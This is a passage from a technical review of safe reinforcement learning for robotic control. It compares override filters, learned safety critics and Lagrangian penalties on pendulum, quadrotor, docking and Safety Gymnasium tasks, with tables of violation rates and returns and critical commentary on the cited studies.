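In most of these experiments, the shield had information that the unshielded agent lacked, so it is unclear whether the difference in violations came from the information or from the power to block actions. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, separated the two effects more clearly by training one agent with an override and another with a Lagrangian penalty, both triggered by the same prediction of danger.

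Their agents decide what control to apply and how long to hold it before looking at the system again. Longer intervals save communication and computation, but they also leave the system uncorrected for longer. The agent earns more for longer intervals, and it can choose between 0.05 and 0.40 seconds for a pendulum and between 0.04 and 0.32 seconds for the other systems. Before each action, a linear model predicts the tilt at the end of the chosen interval τ:

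predicted tilt = tilt + τ × rate of tilt + ½τ² × predicted acceleration

If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the override replaces the action with the output of a standard controller, computed beforehand from the same model, and holds it for the shortest interval. This type of safety filter is called run-time assurance.

For the pendulum, the threshold is 0.15 radians (8.6°), and the linear model gives an acceleration of 15 × tilt + 3 × torque. Suppose the pendulum is at 0.05 radians and tilting further at 0.3 radians per second. If the agent applies no torque for 0.4 seconds, the predicted tilt is 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.23, so the override takes over. With an interval of 0.05 seconds, the predicted tilt is about 0.066 and the filter allows the action. The filter also allows a torque of −1 for 0.4 seconds, because the predicted tilt is then −0.01.

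The Lagrangian agent receives a penalty of λ whenever the prediction exceeds the threshold, but the system still carries out its action. A violation in this study is a time step on which the actual tilt exceeds the threshold. The table compares DQN agents, averaged over three seeds, at the checkpoint with the highest average reward per step and at the end of training. The override agent had zero violations in every row, so the table instead gives the share of steps on which the override intervened.

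| Task | Model | Violations, Lagrangian | Mean interval, Lagrangian | Interventions, override | Mean interval, override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Best checkpoint | 7.95% | 0.304 s | 0.37% | 0.385 s |
| Pendulum | Final | 43.49% | 0.193 s | 0.51% | 0.343 s |
| Cart with a pole | Best checkpoint | 0.00% | 0.149 s | 0.04% | 0.308 s |
| Cart with a pole | Final | 0.26% | 0.121 s | 11.61% | 0.150 s |
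| Planar quadrotor | Best checkpoint | 35.40% | 0.188 s | 1.96% | 0.281 s |
| Planar quadrotor | Final | 59.35% | 0.132 s | 12.23% | 0.151 s |

At the best checkpoints, the override agent had longer intervals than the Lagrangian agent on every task and fewer violations on the pendulum and the quadrotor. Neither agent had any violations on the cart. By then the override rarely intervened, so its agent had largely learned not to propose dangerous actions. Both agents used the same algorithm, tasks and weight on long intervals. The Lagrangian agent also received its penalty for predicted danger, so unlike the one in Ascari and colleagues' grid experiments, it did not have to wait for a violation to learn that an action was unsafe. A lack of warning therefore can't explain its violations, which makes this a more direct test of enforcement than the grid experiments.

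The two agents also differed in other ways. The override agent lost 100 points for each intervention, so it had a heavy correction penalty as well as a filter. The Lagrangian penalty grew slowly because each update to λ added 0.01 times the amount by which the warning rate exceeded its budget of 0.01. Starting from zero, λ would need more than 10,000 updates to reach 100, even if every step triggered a warning. The override agent also experienced the backup controller's recoveries, while the Lagrangian agent had to discover its own. Haroon and colleagues chose the weights on long intervals by testing the override agent. These weights were high, giving a bonus of up to 8 points per decision on the pendulum and 16 on the other two tasks, compared with at most 2 points for stability. A Lagrangian agent with a lower weight might have committed fewer violations.

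The final pendulum figure of 43.49% has a standard deviation of 48.55 points across the three seeds, which is possible only if one seed was in violation on more than 90% of steps and the other two averaged less than 20%. The quadrotor result is more consistent, with a standard deviation of 12.54 points. On the cart, the violation threshold of 12° is also the angle at which the episode ends, so each episode can include at most one violating step, and an episode that fails after 200 steps has a violation rate of only 0.5%. The final Lagrangian agent has a near-zero violation rate on this task, but Haroon and colleagues report that its episodes often ended early. On the pendulum and quadrotor, a violation is less serious than a fall, because episodes continue until the tilt reaches 60° and 30° respectively.

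Haroon and colleagues describe the override's zero violations as true by construction, but their proof shows only that the backup controller reduces a combined measure of tilt, speed and position in the linear model. They note that the tilt alone can still grow for a time. For example, the pendulum's equations show that at 0.10 radians and 0.8 radians per second, the check allows the agent to apply no torque for 0.05 seconds, because the predicted tilt is 0.142 radians, below the 8.6° threshold. The pendulum is then still moving at more than 0.8 radians per second, and even full torque would stop it only at about 16°. The check misses this because it predicts the next tilt, not whether the system can still recover. Predictive safety filters, which researchers have also used on quadrotors, plan a full recovery over several steps. The zero violations in Haroon and colleagues' tests are therefore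 strong evidence about the trained agents, but they do not guarantee safety in every state.

The override also still worked when the model was inaccurate. When Haroon and colleagues made the pendulum 30% lighter than in the model, the override intervened on about 30% of steps and the average interval fell to 0.246 seconds, but all 100 test episodes ran to the end.

The penalty did much better in their last comparison, which used a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables, SAC instead of DQN, and one seed. The Lagrangian agent had no violations and an average interval of about 0.31 seconds, compared with 0.30 for the override agent, whose override never intervened. Haroon and colleagues suggest that SAC's preference for varied actions keeps the policy away from the constraint. SAC agents trained with the override on the three smaller tasks also almost never triggered it, but the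 Lagrangian comparison on those tasks used only DQN. Some of the large violation rates in the table may therefore come from DQN's instability, and training a Lagrangian agent with SAC on those tasks would show how much.

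## Experiments with filters that are themselves learned

A filter requires information about which states are unsafe, how actions change the state, and how to get back to safety. In most of the experiments with known models, engineers supplied all of this before training. When they can't, the filter has to learn some of it from data, which may have to include violations, as it does for a penalty-trained agent. How many violations the filter needs depends on which part it learns and where the data come from.

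### Learning danger from violations

The most direct approach is a safety critic, like the one in Ascari and colleagues' option shield. In its usual form, the critic estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation, and the filter blocks any action whose estimate is above a threshold. Let c be 1 if the current step is a violation and 0 otherwise. A typical critic moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards this target:

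c + (1 − c)γQ(s′, a′)

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action. A violation sets the target to 1, and repeated updates spread high values back to the steps before it. If the data contain no violations, c is always 0 and nothing pushes the estimates up, so the critic is no more useful for predicting violations than a penalty the agent has never received.

A critic can still take fewer violations than a penalty to steer the agent away from a dangerous action. In the delivery example, the Lagrangian penalty took about ten violations to make the detour the better choice. Suppose a critic's estimate of the shortcut's danger starts at 0 and moves 10% of the way towards 1 after each violation, and the filter blocks actions with estimates above 0.2. The estimate is 0.1 after one violation, 0.19 after two and 0.27 after three, so the filter blocks the shortcut from then on. It does so however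 much extra reward the shortcut offers, because it uses only the danger estimate.

The block also lasts, because a robot that can't take the shortcut collects no new data about it and the critic's estimate stays high. A multiplier falls again while the agent behaves safely. A lasting block is useful when the critic is right, but the robot never gathers the evidence that would correct a mistaken estimate.

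Early work on safety critics trained them on violations collected before the agent started its new task. Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) trained a critic in one set of tasks and environments, then used it to restrict the agent's actions while it learned a new task. In Recovery RL (2021), Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a critic on stored data that included violations, and gave control to a separate recovery policy whenever the critic predicted danger. Both methods make sense if violations do less harm in the earlier stage, for example in a simulator, but a count that starts with the new task omits those earlier violations.

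He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, introduced latent shielding, which looks further ahead. Their agent learns a model of how its observations change with its actions, and a second network learns to predict which of the model's internal states are violations. Before each action, the shield simulates several futures in the model, with the agent's policy choosing the later actions. It intervenes if the fraction of futures containing a predicted violation exceeds a threshold. With 20 futures and a threshold of 0.1, for example, it intervenes if at least three contain one. When it intervenes, the shield tries other actions, and picks one at random if none looks safe.

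In latent shielding, the agent starts with episodes of random actions, then trains with the shield off until the violation predictor's error stops falling. If the shield were on from the start, an untrained predictor might label every state unsafe, and the shield would then block the exploration needed to correct it. Delaying the shield avoids this problem but allows violations while it is off.

According to He and colleagues, latent shielding reduced unsafe behaviour during training, although it has no formal guarantee. The agent also received a negative reward whenever the shield or the environment detected a violation, so some of the improvement may have come from this penalty.

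### A learned critic with a risk budget

The probabilistic shield that Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall tested in grid worlds needed a model to compute the lowest risk achievable from each state. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces that model with a critic that learns from the costs the agent incurs. The critic estimates the lowest total future cost still achievable after each action, and a backup policy learns to choose the action with the lowest estimate.

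The shield changes the probabilities of actions instead of ruling actions out. Suppose the agent has 5 units of cost left in its budget. Its proposed mix of actions has an expected future cost of 8, and the backup action has an expected future cost of 2. Ignoring discounting, the shield switches to the backup action with probability:

λ = (8 − 5) / (8 − 2) = 0.5

The expected cost is then 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which exactly uses up the budget.

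ProSh therefore limits average cost and allows violations within that limit. With a limit of 0.5 violations per trip, it would let the delivery robot take the shortcut on half its trips. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a similar example to defend their method, arguing that a shield that blocks every risky action gives up reward the constraint permits. That argument matters little to an engineer who wants no violations.

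The formal guarantee depends on the critic. If the agent starts with a budget x₀, its expected discounted cost is at most:

x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ_c)

Here Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions, and γ_c is the discount factor for costs. The experiments used γ_c = 0.995, which makes the second term 400Δ. A Δ of 0.01 adds 4 to the bound, and a Δ of 0.1 adds 40, while the cost limits were only 5 and 10. The designer can compensate by starting with a smaller budget, but has to know Δ to choose that budget. The bound holds throughout training, but it guarantees little at the start, when the critic has seen few costs and its errors are likely to be large.

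In practice ProSh did better than this bound suggests. The tests covered six Safety Gymnasium tasks with three seeds each, with a cost limit of 5 on the two goal tasks and 10 on the others. ProSh's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training on the two speed tasks, and after a short initial period on the two tasks where a robot circles inside a boundary. On the goal tasks, its average cost was within the limit, but the spread across seeds extended above it. CPO and a Lagrangian version of TD3 exceeded the limit on most tasks.

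Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe several of these results as "absolute safety", by which they mean that cost stayed below the limit of 10. A robot that broke its speed limit on nine steps of every episode would meet this definition. The constraint also allows violations during training, and ProSh's critic learns what is dangerous from them.

One penalty method, a PPO version of Sootla and colleagues' cost-budget method, stayed within the limit about as well as ProSh, although it never blocks an action. It earned the highest reward of any method on the hopping robot, less than ProSh on the circle tasks, and almost nothing on the goal tasks. ProSh's advantage over the strictest penalty method was therefore mainly in reward, as was the earlier probabilistic shield's advantage over CPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

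### Learning the dynamics when the danger is known

Designers often know which states are unsafe without knowing exactly how the system moves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a shield for this situation. The designer supplies the unsafe states, a simple backup controller, and a region where this controller can keep the system indefinitely. A Gaussian process learns the dynamics. In the experiments, however, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the backup controller and its region from the equations of motion or the simulator, so the method also used prior knowledge of the dynamics.

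Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the system took that action and then followed the backup controller, typically for 20 steps. Each predicted state is a region whose size reflects noise and the model's uncertainty. The shield allows the action only if all these regions avoid the unsafe states and the last one lies inside the backup controller's region.

Suppose a vehicle has a speed limit of 0.01, and the model predicts a speed of 0.008 with a standard deviation of 0.0002. The shield adds a margin of 3.82 standard deviations to the predicted speed. The sum is 0.0088, which is below the limit, so the action passes this part of the check. If the standard deviation were 0.001, the sum would be 0.0118, and the shield would reject the action.

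This rule could in principle avoid violations from the start, because a model with little data should be very uncertain, and the shield should then block almost everything. But it works only if the model estimates its uncertainty correctly. If the model estimates its typical error at 0.0002 when it is 0.001, the shield allows actions that it should reject. Goodall and Belardinelli found that poorly calibrated models led to temporary violations early in training. Training also begins with a store of random experience, which the model needs before it can predict anything. In Cheng and colleagues' pendulum experiment, a Gaussian process learned during training without any violations, but it only had to correct an approximate model supplied by the designers.

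The table gives returns at the end of training, averaged over five runs, so it does not show violations from early in training. Model predictive shielding (MPS) and its dynamic extension (DMPS) also use a backup controller, but they use the exact dynamics and ran without noise or disturbances. All three shields had a safety probability of 1.000 on every task, and the table gives the safety probability for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in brackets. This probability is presumably the share of episodes without a violation, since Goodall and Belardinelli compare it with a bound for whole episodes.

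| Task | Gaussian-process shield | MPS | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 (1.000) | 188.0 (0.910) |
| Cart-pole, second task | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| Obstacle 1 | 32.2 | 8.31 | 32.7 | 32.5 (1.000) | 32.9 (1.000) |
| Obstacle 2 | 22.9 | −1.82 | 20.2 | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
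| Obstacle 3 | 4.69 | −0.67 | 4.28 | 8.56 (0.900) | 33.4 (0.148) |
| Obstacle 4 | 15.5 | −1.12 | 11.3 | 8.56 (0.924) | 33.4 (0.000) |
| Road, one dimension | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 (0.974) | 22.9 (0.000) |
| Road, two dimensions | 23.9 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 (0.969) | 24.1 (0.073) |
| Hopping robot | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1005 (0.976) | 624 (0.000) |

Among the agents with perfect safety, the Gaussian-process shield had the highest return on five tasks and tied for the highest on two. On mountain car, it had the highest return of any agent. The car's engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car has to gain speed by rolling back up the opposite slope without hitting a wall there. Reaching the top earns 100, minus a small penalty for effort, so CPO's average return of −30.4 means that it usually failed to reach the top.

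The tradeoff between reward and perfect safety is clearest in the second cart-pole task. CPO earned about five times as much reward as the shield and kept 98% of its episodes safe. Its cost limit was 0.01, and an episode ends at the first violation, so CPO was allowed roughly one unsafe episode in 100 and had about two. If a fallen pole does little harm, most engineers would choose CPO here.

MPS and DMPS also had low returns on this task with exact models, so the learned model is probably not the main reason for the shield's low return. All three shields keep the system in states from which it can recover. The backup controller brings the cart back to the centre, but the task rewards the cart for moving away.

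PPO-Lagrangian is a weak baseline. On six of the ten tasks, it violated the constraint in at least 85% of episodes. On the one-dimensional road, it broke the speed limit in every episode and still had a slightly lower return than the shielded agent, so a working penalty should have removed the violations with almost no loss of return. CPO is a fairer baseline, since at least 90% of its episodes were safe on every task. Both penalty agents also have identical returns and standard errors on the third and fourth obstacle tasks, which suggests a copying mistake in the published table.

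On the hopping robot, the shield overrode the agent on every step because the backup controller's region was so small that almost every state looked unrecoverable. The perfect safety record there is therefore due to the backup controller alone. The return of 1,000 is just the reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these safety records. It adds up the risk permitted at each step, so 200 steps at 0.0001 give a lower bound of 0.98 on the probability of a safe episode. Goodall and Belardinelli give the risk per step as 0.00001, but the published bounds mostly match 0.0001. The prediction regions are also too small for the proof. A margin of 3.82 standard deviations covers about 99.99% of a normal distribution in one dimension, but a region of the same radius covers only about 99.4% in four dimensions, as on cart-pole. The proof also assumes that predictions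 are normally distributed. Goodall and Belardinelli's own tests rejected this assumption for the later steps of the recovery plan on the obstacle tasks, though the deviations were small.

### Learning a filter in a simulator

A designer can also train the whole filter in a simulator before the agent starts its task. Lavanakul and colleagues (2024) did this with discriminating hyperplanes, which separate the allowed actions from the forbidden ones in each state. The barrier filter for a robot approaching a wall has such a boundary, at a speed of half the distance. A network can learn these boundaries from examples labelled using a safe set that engineers have already verified, so training requires no violations. It can also learn them without labels through reinforcement learning, which identifies the actions that lead to failure by trial and error.

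Oh and colleagues also learned their filters by reinforcement learning, for a car robot in two Safety Gymnasium tasks. In Goal, the car has to reach a fixed target without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In Circle, it gets more reward for driving fast along a circle inside a similar wall. The obstacles stay in the same place in every episode, unlike in the original Safety Gym tasks.

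Each task had its own fallback policy, trained to stay as safe as possible, and its own value function, trained to estimate how safe each state is. Both learn from a safety margin, the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 0.02 metres. The value of a state is the smallest margin the car would reach if it drove as safely as possible from there, so a negative value means the car can no longer avoid a violation.

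The network can learn from near misses when it is trained on a safety margin instead of a cost of 0 or 1. If the car passes a pillar with 0.05 metres to spare, the margin is 0.03 metres, while an ordinary cost would be zero. Learning the filter should therefore require fewer collisions, but it may still need some, and the study doesn't report how many occurred in the two million steps of filter training.

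The two filters use this learned information differently. The value-based filter relies on the value function's estimate and switches to the fallback policy when that estimate is too low. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and chose 0.4 for Goal and 0.1 for Circle, aiming for high return and few violations. If the true value of a state is −0.1 but the network estimates 0.5, the filter lets the agent continue even though a crash is already unavoidable.

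The rollout-based filter instead simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car slows almost to a stop without a violation. A stopped car stays safe because the obstacles don't move. If the fallback policy is poor, the filter finds fewer successful recoveries and blocks more actions, but the car is still safe. Thumm and colleagues' shield used the same principle with a braking plan based on known equations.

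The rollout-based filter depends on an accurate simulation. In these experiments the simulator was also the environment, so its predictions could be exact. On a real car, an error in the predicted braking distance could lead to a collision no matter how well the fallback policy had learned.

Oh and colleagues added each filter to SAC and compared the results with CPO and ordinary SAC, using five seeds. They counted violations over 100,000 training steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

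| Agent | Violations, Goal | Violations, Circle |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | 0 | 0 |
| SAC, value-based filter | Fewer than either baseline | Fewer than either baseline |
| Ordinary SAC | Second most | Most |
| CPO | Most | Second most |

The filters did not reduce return. On Goal, both filtered agents matched ordinary SAC. CPO earned much less in the same number of steps but caught up when trained to convergence. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter earned significantly more than all the others. CPO had learned little by 150,000 steps, and after much longer training it only matched ordinary SAC and the agent with the value-based filter.

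The higher return on Circle probably comes from better training data. Fast driving earns more reward but also makes it easier to hit the wall, which ends the episode. With the filter, the agent could practise driving fast without these interruptions, and it learned sooner. On Goal, the direct route often avoids the obstacles, so the filter had less to prevent. Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter doesn't reduce the best achievable safe return, but that doesn't explain why the filtered agent earned more than the unfiltered one, since ordinary SAC could in principle have learned the same fast, safe driving.

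Ordinary SAC is the closest comparison because the filtered agents use the same algorithm, whereas CPO typically needs far more data and had smaller networks. However, ordinary SAC received no explicit penalty. It lost only the reward it could have earned after a crash, which was enough to make violations less frequent as training went on. The study didn't test SAC with a tuned penalty or a Lagrangian multiplier, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining gap a penalty could have closed.

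Oh and colleagues point out that a learned filter can also be reused for any number of task policies, as long as the dynamics and the unsafe states stay the same. If the car later had to visit a different target among the same pillars, the agent could learn the new route with the old filter, without committing more violations to learn where the pillars are. Moving the pillars would change the unsafe states, so the filter might need retraining.

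## Violations after training, with the filter kept and with it removed

Most of the filtered agents described so far kept their filter during testing, so their records of zero violations don't show whether the agents would be safe without it. An engineer may have to remove the filter because it takes too long to compute on the robot's own hardware, or because it needs obstacle positions that only a simulator can supply. The agent's safety then depends on what it learned while the filter was correcting it.

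To measure violations after training, researchers have to test the same agent with its filter running and with it removed. A full comparison also includes agents trained without a filter, tested with and without one, which makes four cases.

### One quadrotor in all four cases

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues ran all four cases on a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor drone. The drone had five seconds to fly a figure-eight, at 50 control steps per second. Each step gave a reward of e^(−2d²), where d is the distance from the target position, so a perfect flight would score 250. The allowed region was 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so following the path exactly would break the constraint at the edges. Speed, tilt and rotation rate also had limits.

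The filter uses a model of the drone to plan 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead. It searches for action sequences that keep the drone within the limits despite bounded model errors and end where a simple controller can keep it safe. It then picks the sequence whose start is closest to what the agent proposed.

All the agents used PPO. Half trained without the filter and received a fixed penalty β for each violating step. The others trained with the filter and a correction penalty with weight α, and started every episode from a state the filter could keep safe. Each setting had five seeds, and the tests used 100 starting states. The table gives the share of training steps in violation and the average return in each kind of test.

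| Training | Violations in training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 82.8% | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, β = 0.01 | 78.0% | 208.3 | 229.0 |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 67.0% | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| No filter, β = 1 | 74.5% | 199.1 | 206.8 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 0.23% | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 0.22% | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 0.22% | 210.7 | 210.7 |
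| Filter, α = 100 | 0.22% | 202.4 | 202.3 |

No agent violated a constraint in the tests with the filter on, regardless of how it was trained. Every agent violated constraints when the filter was removed, although less often as β or α increased. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues show the violations without the filter only in a plot, so the returns are the clearest numerical measure of how much each agent relied on its filter.

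The agent with α = 1 had learned to fly only with the filter's help. It had the highest return with the filter on, 214.1, but earned only 31.2 with it off. A drone that stayed about 28 centimetres from its target throughout would earn 214.1, and one that stayed about a metre away would earn 31.2.

At α = 10, the average return was the same in both tests, but the standard deviation rose from 14 with the filter to 50 without it. No flight can earn more than 250, so a standard deviation that large means some flights went badly wrong. If one flight in twenty earned nothing and the rest averaged 222, the mean and standard deviation would be close to those measured without the filter. At α = 100, the standard deviation rose only from 13.4 to 19.1, so that agent depended less on its filter, but it also had a lower return.

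The agents trained without a filter all got higher returns when they flew without one. This makes sense because the best path leaves the allowed region, which the filter prevents. The higher returns therefore came with violations.

The training figures somewhat overstate the filter's effect, because the penalty-trained agents could start in states where a violation was already unavoidable, and their episodes continued after a violation. But when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested each change to training separately, filtering the actions alone brought training violations close to zero. The remaining 0.22% occurred because the filter was allowed to exceed the limits, with a penalty, when it could find no plan within them.

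The unfiltered agents all had fixed penalties, and none converged with β above 1. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tried CPO, which didn't learn the task, but they report no Lagrangian agent. A self-adjusting multiplier might have given a better trade-off than the four fixed values.

The filter also made each training step about five times slower. The fastest penalty-trained agent needed 1.8 times as many steps to reach a return of 200 as the filtered agent with α = 10, but the filtered agent would still take longer in a simulator. It could be faster on a real drone, where a control step takes the same time with or without the filter.

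### Why corrected mistakes teach so little

Like the delivery robot, a filtered agent can keep proposing unsafe actions because the filter turns many different proposals into the same action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. A projection filter replaces every unsafe proposal that lies directly outward from a point on the boundary of the safe set with the action at that point. These proposals all lead to the same reward and next state, so they have the same value. The agent's value estimate is therefore flat in the direction that leads back to safety, and a learning algorithm that follows the estimate's slope gets no guidance in that direction.

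In the earlier example, the barrier filter limits a robot two metres from a wall to 1.0 metre per second. Suppose the reward is the robot's actual speed, and its proposed speeds vary randomly around a mean with a standard deviation of 0.1. The filter reduces proposals of 1.2, 1.5 and 3.0 to 1.0, so they all earn 1.0, while a proposal of 0.9 earns 0.9. Because only proposals below the limit lower the reward, learning pushes the mean above the limit, and the agent ends up proposing speeds that would be dangerous without the filter.

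A correction penalty makes the proposals distinguishable again. The reward becomes the executed speed minus α times the squared correction, so with α = 1 the robot loses 0.04 for proposing 1.2 and 0.25 for proposing 1.5. The best mean proposal is now the one that satisfies:

probability of proposing less than 1.0 = 2α × average excess over 1.0

The left side is the gain from proposing slightly higher speeds, and the right side is the extra penalty. Proposals within the limit count as zero excess. Solving this for four weights gives these results.

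| α | Mean proposed speed | Proposals above the limit | Mean executed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 96% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 81% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 41% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 10% | 0.87 |

If the engineer removes the filter and the robot drives at its mean proposed speed, it breaks the limit after training with a weight α of 0.1 or 1 but stays within it after training with 10 or 100. The low weights give the best return with the filter running, so someone who tuned α on that return alone would pick an agent that depends on its filter. These weights can't be transferred to the drone, which has different units, but the drone's results follow a similar pattern.

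Aliasing also affects designs that build the filter into the policy and differentiate through it. In these designs, the value estimate covers only safe actions, so it isn't flat, but the projection has zero slope in the outward direction and cancels the signal there. Markgraf and colleagues argue that this version is worse, because an imperfect value estimate can accidentally keep some slope while the projection's slope is exactly zero. Their experiments support this. With TD3, agents with the filter built in failed to converge in several runs on the harder tasks, while agents that treated the filter as part of the environment had no convergence failures.

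They also counted how often the filter intervened for agents trained with different correction penalties. The next table gives average interventions per test episode, with return in brackets, for agents that treated the filter as part of the environment. A2C is a policy-gradient algorithm related to PPO.

| Task and algorithm | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
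| Quadrotor, TD3 | 194 (−49) | 170 (−50) | 64 (−44) | 46 (−43) |
| Quadrotor, A2C | 200 (−66) | 162 (−50) | 98 (−53) | 80 (−52) |
| Pendulum, A2C | 170 (−177) | 1 (−33) | 0.5 (−25) | 39 (−156) |
| Navigation, TD3 | 84 (−34) | 86 (−34) | 80 (−33) | 97 (−48) |
| Navigation, A2C | 57 (−19) | 66 (−22) | 97 (−41) | 100 (−56) |

On the quadrotor, the penalty greatly reduced interventions and usually improved return, as Krasowski and colleagues had found on a similar task. In the navigation task, an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, so the best action is often at the edge of the safe set. The penalty reduced return in this task and, in most cases, increased interventions.

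Surprisingly, the penalty on corrections led to more of them, possibly because it depends on the squared size of the correction. Ten corrections of 0.01 together incur a thousandth of the penalty for a single correction of 1, so an agent that stops beside an obstacle and keeps pushing gently against it is penalized very little. Each of those small corrections still adds as much to the intervention count as a large one. The falling returns fit this explanation, since an agent that stopped there would not reach the goal.

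Building the filter into the policy worked better for navigation once the agent had an extra loss equal to the squared correction. With TD3, interventions fell from 82 to about 42 per episode and return rose from −51 to about −26. This loss affects only the current action, whereas a reward penalty also trains the agent to avoid places likely to lead to corrections later. That broader avoidance can do harm in a task that requires passing close to obstacles. Differentiating through the filter increased the computation needed for training by a factor of 2 to 10.

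Markgraf and colleagues didn't test their agents without the filter. Fewer interventions suggest that an agent would be safer without it, but the filter also determines which states the agent visits. Once the filter is removed, a single mistake can take the agent into states it has never seen.

### Spacecraft docking with the filter removed

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the largest direct test of dependence on the filter. They trained 880 agents, with ten seeds per setting, and ran 100 test episodes for each with the filter on and off. The agents controlled either a pendulum or a spacecraft that had to dock with another in two or three dimensions.

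In the docking tasks, the spacecraft's speed limit falls as it gets closer to its target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205 × distance

A violation is a step above the speed limit, which is about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres and 0.24 at 20 metres. Hamilton and colleagues tested replacement filters, which switch to a backup controller, and barrier filters. One version of each used a safe set computed in advance, and the other simulated the backup controller to check for a recovery.

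The table gives violating steps per episode for PPO agents, all tested without a filter.

| Task and filter | No filter or penalty | Filter only | Filter and correction penalty | Violation penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, replacement, precomputed | 132 | 155 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2D, replacement, simulated | 144 | 148 | 148 | 1.0 |
| 2D, barrier, precomputed | 126 | 127 | 153 | 1.2 |
| 2D, barrier, simulated | 144 | 115 | 156 | 1.0 |
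| 3D, replacement, precomputed | 154 | 134 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3D, replacement, simulated | 149 | 152 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 3D, barrier, precomputed | 175 | 133 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| 3D, barrier, simulated | 135 | 90 | 78 | 1.3 |

Agents in the "no filter or penalty" and "violation penalty only" columns never trained with a filter, so differences within each of those columns show how much results vary between batches of agents.

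Once the filter was removed, agents trained with it and no penalty were about as unsafe as agents trained with no safety measure. The filter had prevented speeding without teaching the agents to slow down. Agents trained with a simple penalty for speeding averaged about one violation per episode in every batch. Hamilton and colleagues therefore rank the violation penalty as the most effective way to train an agent for use without a filter. They recommend the filter with a correction penalty if the agent also has to be safe while it learns.

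The correction penalty worked with some filters but not others, and its small size may be part of the reason. Each intervention reduced the reward by 0.001, while each speeding step reduced it by at least 0.1. The agent in the second row still needed 108 corrections per episode with the filter on, but the total penalty for them was only about 0.11, compared with a return of nearly 2.

Some of the filters also seem to have let the spacecraft exceed the speed limit. In the tests, an episode could lose little more than 3 points for reasons other than speeding. The filter-only agents in the first row averaged −22.5 with their filter running, so they must have exceeded the limit on many steps. The filter in the second row prevented speeding, and its agents averaged 2.0. In 3D, both replacement filters allowed some speeding. The published list of reward terms suggests that agents with a correction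 penalty were also penalized for any speeding their filter failed to prevent. If so, those trained with a replacement filter that allowed speeding received the same signal as the penalty-only agents. They would have learned from real violations, and the correction penalty itself would deserve less of the credit.

This explanation fits all four replacement filters but not the barrier filters in 2D. The barrier filters also let some violations through, and agents trained with the penalty learned to obey the speed limit while the filter was running. But these agents still needed about 200 corrections per episode and exceeded the limit once the filter was removed. A barrier filter makes small corrections early, so an agent may never have to control its own speed. Hamilton and colleagues similarly suggest that replacement filters leave the agent more room to explore because they intervene only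 at the last moment.

Dependence on the filter also varied between agents with the same settings. The agents in the second row with a correction penalty docked successfully in 73% of episodes with the filter and 46% without it, with a large spread. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the random seed used in training partly determines whether an agent becomes dependent.

Almost all the agents kept the pendulum upright for the full 200 steps without a filter, including those that had never received a penalty. The reward already favours staying upright, so agents have an incentive to avoid danger even without the filter. The exception was PPO when Hamilton and colleagues credited rewards to the executed action instead of the proposed one. Those agents never let the pendulum fall with the filter on, but without it they kept it upright for only 65 steps on average. PPO assumes that it is learning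 from actions its own policy chose, which isn't true when rewards are credited to the filter's actions.

The same change to PPO produced a misleading violation count in docking. In the 2D task with the precomputed replacement filter, agents trained with this change had 18 violating steps per filter-off episode, compared with 155 for the filter-only agents. But their episodes lasted only 18 steps, so they were speeding almost the whole time. The SAC results are also hard to interpret, because almost none of those agents learned to dock.

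Haroon and colleagues also tested their method with the override and its penalty both removed. The quadrotor's deviation from its target state tripled, from 2.33 to 6.99, and the average interval between control decisions fell from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds. These agents apparently also trained without the override, so the result shows how much it helped overall but not whether an agent trained with it could later do without it.

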